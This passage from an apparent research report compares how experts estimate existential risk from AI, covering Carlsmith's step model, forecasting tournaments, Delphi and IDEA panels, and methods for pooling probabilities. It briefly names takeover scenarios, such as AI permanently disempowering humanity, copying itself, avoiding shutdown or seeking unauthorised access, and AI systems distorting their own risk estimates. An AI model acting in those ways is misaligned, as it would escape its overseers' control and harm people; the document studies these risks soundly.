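| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Nate Soares's more than 77%. Comparing answers step by step shows where such differences come from. Replacing Thorstad's answers to the third and fifth steps with Carlsmith's 40% for each raises his overall estimate to 0.7%.

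The superforecasters put the probability of the first three steps happening together at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they thought the last three were about 50 times less likely than he did. Readers who saw only the totals, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, would probably assume that the superforecasters were less worried about every step.

Part of that disagreement is about values rather than the future. The last step is whether it would be a catastrophe for humans to lose power permanently, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. The superforecasters' median probability was 40%, while Carlsmith's was 95%. The definition of climate sensitivity doesn't depend on whether warming is bad.

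Carlsmith did not treat the numbers as measurements. The total ranged from about 1% with optimistic choices for the steps to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and Carlsmith's own best estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which arguments came to mind. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell from the note which of them had changed.

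### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes the estimate too low. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. Carlsmith also got about 5% from a version with three steps, but had deliberately kept the versions consistent.

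Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%. A candidate who had passed four stages was evidently stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to pass the others. Forecasters find it hard to allow for this sort of surprise in advance.

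Some of the reviewers' answers suggest that Carlsmith's steps had this effect. Ben Garfinkel's steps multiplied to 0.4%, but Garfinkel would have guessed about 2% directly. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% are weaker evidence, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. These gaps also do not show which answer is right, since a direct guess could be too high because it overlooks something that has to happen first.

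Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen. Nobody should object to multiplying the chances of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark on the same day. The difficulty is choosing steps that match the real uncertainties. Carlsmith had already considered linking the fifth step more closely to the fourth, and was sympathetic to Soares's argument that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

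*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing ways for a disaster to happen can bias an estimate upwards. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster. In an example from Soares, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (a 50% chance), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which gives it a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without having all three.

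Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* proposes using two approaches to bound the risk. A sequence of steps to catastrophe like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it leaves out other routes. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead list four ways humanity might survive: technical progress stalls, society stops developing AI, AI has safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 41%. This is an upper bound because they may have missed a way to survive, such as many powerful AI systems preventing one another from taking over. Adding a fifth way with the same chance of failure would lower the risk to 33%.

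The bounds hold only if the probabilities for the listed steps are accurate. Someone who exaggerates the probability of each step in a sequence can produce a "lower bound" above the true risk. Dung's method can still expose mistakes, because a lower bound above the upper bound means at least one of them is wrong.

### How climate feedbacks differ

Climate scientists also split their question into parts, but they add feedbacks, whereas Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps. They can estimate many of the feedbacks from satellite data and then compare the total with past climates and recent warming, but nobody can check Carlsmith's product in this way.

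Errors also build up quickly when people multiply probabilities. Lowering each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a fifth reduces his overall estimate from 5% to 1.7%, while raising each by a fifth increases it to 13%. Errors in climate feedbacks can grow too, as Roe and Baker showed, but errors in different feedbacks can cancel.

Both methods go wrong if people treat related parts as independent. Forster and colleagues list water vapour and the temperature profile of the air as one feedback, which is sensible because changes in the two tend to offset each other. Forecasters could similarly merge Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps if they cannot judge them separately.

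### Which parts come closest to a measurement

The early steps most resemble a measurable quantity. Researchers can test whether an AI system outperforms experts at a given task, how well it plans and what it costs to run. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) claims that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and researchers can test this too. Researchers can also count how often a system seeks unauthorised access during an experiment, although it may behave differently elsewhere.

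Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones like these, but they warn that the easiest ones to measure may not matter much. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought passing those exams would reveal little about whether AI could replace workers, let alone threaten humanity.

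The later steps depend on how people respond to a serious failure, and the historical comparisons are loose. Soares points out that the Covid pandemic did trillions of dollars of damage, yet governments did not ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which led to a strong reaction although they did much less damage. Carlsmith expects that an AI that killed 50 million people before humans regained control would provoke research bans. Soares agrees that it might, but thinks an AI that could kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone.

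Better measurements of AI systems may therefore not bring the estimates much closer together. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed by a factor of two on the first three steps and by a factor of about 50 on the last three. Most of the uncertainty in climate sensitivity also came from one poorly understood part, clouds, but scientists could observe clouds every day.

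## Which ways of questioning experts have been tried on AI risk, and what did they achieve?

Most estimates of AI risk come from surveys whose respondents answer once and never hear what the others thought. Since 2022, researchers have also tried slower procedures, in which participants write down their reasons, see each other's answers and can change their own. Two of these projects asked about human extinction and similar disasters. A third compared 24 risks from AI, and a fourth asked about the separate steps of a cyberattack.

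### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Hadshar describes four stages, in which participants refined their individual forecasts by working in teams.

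The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it rewarded good written reasons as well as accuracy. For events after 2030, it rewarded participants for how accurately they predicted each other's forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
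|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it was eight times theirs.

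The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that it could use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's arguments materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for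 the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

The first observation is weak support, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would honestly give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger, because it concerns something the participants could have known.

The people who guessed other participants' forecasts best also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. These results are weak grounds for trusting the best guessers more. The experts' median comes from only five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better at predicting the experts. Many of them had discussed forecasts together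 for years, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

The disagreement mattered less for some decisions than one would expect from the numbers. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

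| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all of them probably reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

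The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule of predicting no change, or a rule of predicting that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

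The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Accuracy in forecasting three years ahead may have little to do with accuracy over the rest of the century, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection. Either way, the results give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

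Answers to a survey after the tournament suggest that accepting faster AI progress would have a limited effect on the superforecasters' estimates of extinction. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070, they raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do.

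The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller and more intensive exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts.

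Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Events outside the discussion caused some of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

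The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding do not explain the result.

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. For example, a worried expert who puts the risk at 25% might give some reassuring event a 20% chance. The expert's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%.

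One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

It is hard for any single question to do much better. If two people give an event the same probability, and that probability is correct, learning whether it happens will on average leave each person's estimate of the risk unchanged, so the average gap between them will not change either. A crux therefore works best when the two sides expect different things to happen soon, and these groups differed mainly about the more distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform human thinking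 in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Because the period was longer and the definition broader, it is unclear how much each contributed to the agreement. Still, a question that stops at 2100 can make a disagreement about timing look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

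The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. An organiser can stop participants from seeing each other's estimates, but can't remove the assumptions they start with.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. Relying on peers in this way could also keep estimates from moving. If each member of a group waits for the others to react, evidence that would have persuaded any of them alone may take longer to have an effect.

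### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about a wider range of harms. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. One expert might answer 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10, while another might put nearly all the points on "minor". Before revising their answers, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and read other experts' comments. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as before and one in which they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

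| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are far above the tournament's for 2030, largely because a million deaths, or a large enough financial loss, would count as a catastrophe.

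Without new precautions, the mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows.

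The experts agreed most on who would suffer from the risks and who should deal with them. They rated the vulnerability of seven groups, such as AI developers and users, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% equaled it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

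The rule probably exaggerates this contrast. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts answered 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement, whereas a median of 3 can occur when only a small share answered 3.

On severity, most experts expected "substantial" harm on average but disagreed sharply about how many points to assign to "catastrophic". They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power. Three rounds of feedback did not remove these differences. Climate scientists had similar trouble with the upper end of the climate sensitivity range, where the evidence was weakest.

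The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. This interval describes the uncertainty in the average, so a reader could easily miss the disagreement within the panel. With a large enough panel, the interval would be narrow even if half the members had answered 3% and the other half 40%.

The average may also be too high. Some experts had volunteered, and all rated the risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than other people do.

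### Estimating a cyberattack step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked experts much narrower questions. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same basic formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is also a product, obtained by multiplying the chances of the steps an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network, running malicious software and moving to other machines. Murray and colleagues first used historical data to estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the numbers in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts estimated the chance of each step assuming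 the previous one had worked.

They tied each question to a test of AI systems' hacking skills. An expert might read a description of a task and estimate how likely criminals would be to succeed at one step of an attack if that were the hardest task their AI could solve. Using harder tasks gave estimates for more capable AI, including systems that did not exist yet.

The experts followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

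1. Each expert worked alone and gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between them, and their reasons.
2. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters.
3. They gave a second set of estimates, again alone.
4. The researchers combined these estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier trial on a single attack step and describes the discussion as a way to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts do not have to agree at the end.

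The work was slow because the experts had to estimate the model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and make all 50 estimates twice. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who were willing. Jackson and colleagues note that few people know enough about both AI and a particular danger to give meaningful answers. Superforecasters might replace some experts, but nobody has shown that they can judge such technical questions.

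Several problems arose even with willing experts. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large for criminals with AI as for criminals without it, apparently ignoring the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues reasoned that people whose best guess is far from everyone else's should give a wider range, unless they know something the others do not. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were almost as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones.

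Another problem was that the experts estimated the average damage and their uncertainty about that average, which makes it easy to give too little weight to a rare attack that costs a hundred times more than usual. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extremes separately, for example by asking for the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

They also worried about anchoring, because the experts who checked the models without AI saw the finished numbers first. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), reports a test of this. The researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and their supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one person, and someone who catches a false number may still accept a plausible one that is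 somewhat too low. Having several experts build the models from scratch would be safer but would cost more.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, the humans' estimates could give an added risk more than ten times as high as the language model's.

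*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes panels made up entirely of language models, including the mediator. Researchers can rerun such a panel with one thing changed, which is almost impossible with busy experts. For instance, they could show a published estimate to one panel and hide it from another to see how language models anchor, though people may anchor differently. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use AI to estimate the danger from AI, particularly if future systems have reasons to distort their answers.

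### Which features helped?

| | Tournament | Sceptics and worried experts | Delphi study | IDEA panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Individual | Organisers chose people for their opposing views | Individual and anonymous | Individual |
| Written reasons | Yes, with prizes | Yes, and long discussions | Optional | Yes, for each estimate |
| What they estimated | Deaths or survivors by a set date | Extinction or collapse by 2100 | Level of harm within five years, across ten kinds | One factor in one kind of attack |
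| Forecasting skill | About half were superforecasters | Nine of 22 were superforecasters | Not required | Advice, practice questions and superforecasters to lead discussion |

Asking experts for their first answers individually is the most direct way to keep them from anchoring on one another, because they have not yet seen the others' numbers. It does not keep them from anchoring on estimates they read beforehand or on their own previous answers. In the later rounds of the Delphi study, the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest choice.

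None of the projects had a comparison group that went through the same rounds without seeing other people's estimates, so they can't show how much this protection helped. In the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, the two sides saw each other's estimates for weeks or months, but their own estimates stayed far apart, so anchoring on the opposing side was evidently weak. Anchoring within each side could have been much stronger, but neither project measured it.

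Written reasons did little to persuade opponents, but they helped organisers find bad questions. The Delphi study included harm to AI systems among its 24 risks, although its scale described only harm to people, property and the environment. The experts' comments showed that they had interpreted the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have thought the experts considered the risk minor.

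The tournament's short-run forecasts could be checked because they concerned precisely defined events. But details in a question can also act as anchors. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in their second scenario in a single sentence because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence the answers. As a result, different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

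The case for training is weaker. Superforecasters, who are identified by their record of success rather than a particular kind of training, were no more accurate than experts in the tournament. The IDEA panel's practice questions resemble the ones that did little to reduce overconfidence in climate interviews. The superforecasters who questioned the panel's reasoning may have helped more, but Murray and colleagues did not test their effect separately.

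Taking the median of the forecasts, which happens after the questioning, is the only one of these methods with a measured benefit against known outcomes. It made the tournament's forecasts considerably more accurate, at least for events within three years.

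## How should estimates that differ a hundredfold be combined?

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of the same AI catastrophe by the same date, and answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The highest answer is 500 times the lowest. Combining the five answers into one figure can give 15.2%, 5% or 4.0%, depending on the method.

### Three ways to get one number

The ordinary average is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts:

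(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) ÷ 5 = 15.2%

The median is the middle answer, 5%.

The third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability *p* has odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.042

Odds of 0.042 correspond to a probability of 0.042 ÷ 1.042, or 4.0%.

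Changing one answer at a time shows how the methods differ.

| Change to the list | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 15.2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 15.2% | 5% | 0% |
| Middle rises from 5% to 10% | 16.2% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the average's 15.2 percentage points, and the one who said 0.1% contributes 0.02. If the second expert had excellent reasons to say 0.01% instead, the average would barely change. The geometric mean of odds would change much more, but it is also sensitive to careless answers of zero. More than a few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered zero, so the geometric mean of their odds would be zero too. An analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number,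 and the result would depend on the number chosen.

The average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, which the post calls a bad answer. The choice of method can change a decision. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe and cost a tenth as much as the damage. Buying it lowers the expected cost if the probability is above 10%, so the five experts' average supports it and the other two methods do not.

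The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the five experts are estimating the same underlying figure and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) calls this assumption implausible, because it implies that forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. The assumption is especially hard to believe when the answers run from 0.1% to 50%. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the average, but nobody can run that comparison on AI catastrophes.

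The median requires the fewest assumptions about extreme answers because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. That protects it from careless answers, but it also discards whatever the experts at either end know.

### Pushing the result towards 0 or 100%

All three methods give a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but the right figure sometimes lies outside that range. In an example from Satopää and his co-authors, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and somebody picks one at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it, which comes up heads, and each correctly estimates a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads.

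If both forecasters watched the same flip, the combined estimate should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips, it should be 4/5, because the two-headed coin is four times as likely as the fair one to land heads twice. Someone who hears only "2/3" from each forecaster cannot tell which combined estimate is right.

Forecasters allow for experts having separate evidence by extremizing, which means moving the pooled estimate further from 50%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), ordinary pooling roughly averages the experts' evidence when adding it up might make more sense, and extremizing has improved forecasts in practice.

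The size of the push matters a lot when the probabilities are small. The post *aggregating forecasts* reports that the best power for one set of forecasts lay between 1.161 and 3.921. For the five experts, the lower power turns 4.0% into 2.5%, and the higher one turns it into about 1 in 250,000. A power of five is the same as multiplying the experts' odds together, as though each had started from 50% and found entirely separate evidence. That gives 1 in 7.5 million, far below the lowest of the five estimates.

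Pushing the average away from 50% may also move it in the wrong direction. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, recommend moving it away from the prior, the estimate everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. They studied how well each method does in the worst case, assuming that each additional expert adds less new information than the last. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. Averaging guarantees about 34%, and averaging and then pushing the result away from a known prior guarantees about 41%.

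In the coin example the prior is 50%, so pushing an estimate away from the prior also pushes it away from 50%. For an AI catastrophe, the two pushes might go in opposite directions. The table applies the push away from the prior to the five experts' odds, doubling their distance from it on a logarithmic scale.

| Prior | Pooled estimate before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
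| 10% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 15% |

If everyone would have estimated the risk at 1% before looking at the evidence, a pooled estimate of 4% means that the evidence has raised their estimates. If several people each have separate evidence, the combined estimate should be higher still. But the sceptics and worried experts who debated AI risk in 2023 started from different assumptions, so an analyst has no agreed prior from which to make this adjustment.

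The case for extremizing is weak when experts share their sources. Neyman and Roughgarden find that it is best not to extremize at all if the experts have identical information. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to decrease when they collaborate, share resources or face a harder problem. Many people who forecast AI risk have read the same books and surveys, and some have argued with one another for months. The model Satopää and colleagues use also assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. Nobody has been able to check that for catastrophes.

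Extremizing does not always help, even on ordinary questions. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing with a power of 2.5 slightly improved one standard measure of accuracy and worsened another.

### Cooke's classical model

The methods described so far count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, the classical model. Bamber's team used it for their 2019 estimates of sea-level rise.

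Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the researchers know the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Over 20 questions, a perfect split would be 1, 9, 9 and 1.

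The calibration score measures how far an expert's results depart from that split. It starts from

*T* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four intervals

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck, using a standard statistical approximation. The table shows scores for increasingly overconfident experts.

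| True values in each interval, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also includes an information score that rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest span that covers every expert's values and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If an interval has probability *p* and takes up a share *r* of that span, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*) over the intervals, averaged over the questions. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

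An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Suppose the expert with wide ranges has a calibration score of 0.62 and the one with narrow ranges has 0.006. Multiplying these by their information scores gives 0.14 and 0.007, so the first expert gets about 95% of the weight. Calibration has the larger effect because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of ten.

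Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions, and then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

### Does the weighting work?

The strongest argument for weighting is that experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

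To see whether luck could explain the differences, they shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

They also tested whether good performance carries over to new questions. They set the weights with 80% of a study's test questions, scored the panel on the rest and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted panel did better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

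That result depends on the scoring method, which multiplied calibration by information, the same product that determines the weights. On calibration alone, the equally weighted panels did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The performance-weighted panels scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Which panel is better depends on the use, and someone planning for a catastrophe might prefer a wide range that is right more often.

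Much of the benefit may come from asking for full distributions. Cooke and colleagues compared each panel's central estimate with the truth. Typical errors from averaging the experts' medians were 1.46 times as large as those from combining their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12%.

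Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to the weighted panel. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Robert Clemen found it ahead in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not after they extended the sample to 40.

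These tests left out one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to the weighted panel. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. On the full record, they deserve equal weight. But if one tail is left out, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The weighted panel then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the missing result it has to predict is a tail. Cooke's objection is sound, although he is defending his own method. An independent team should repeat the later tests.

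The weights can also be unstable. The ice sheet study had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight with some groups and all of it with others.

### Fair test questions for AI risk

In at least 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the weighted panel's estimates were identical to those of its best-scoring member. If that happened with the five AI experts, the pooled estimate could be any of their answers, from 0.1% to 50%, depending on who did best on the test, so the choice of test questions would matter a great deal.

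Questions about AI progress are the obvious candidates for test questions, but many of them depend on the same thing. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that the calibration score assumes test questions are independent. If one surprise affects many of them, a well-calibrated expert will miss them together and look badly overconfident. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

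Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve this. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them provides less information than 15 independent questions. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

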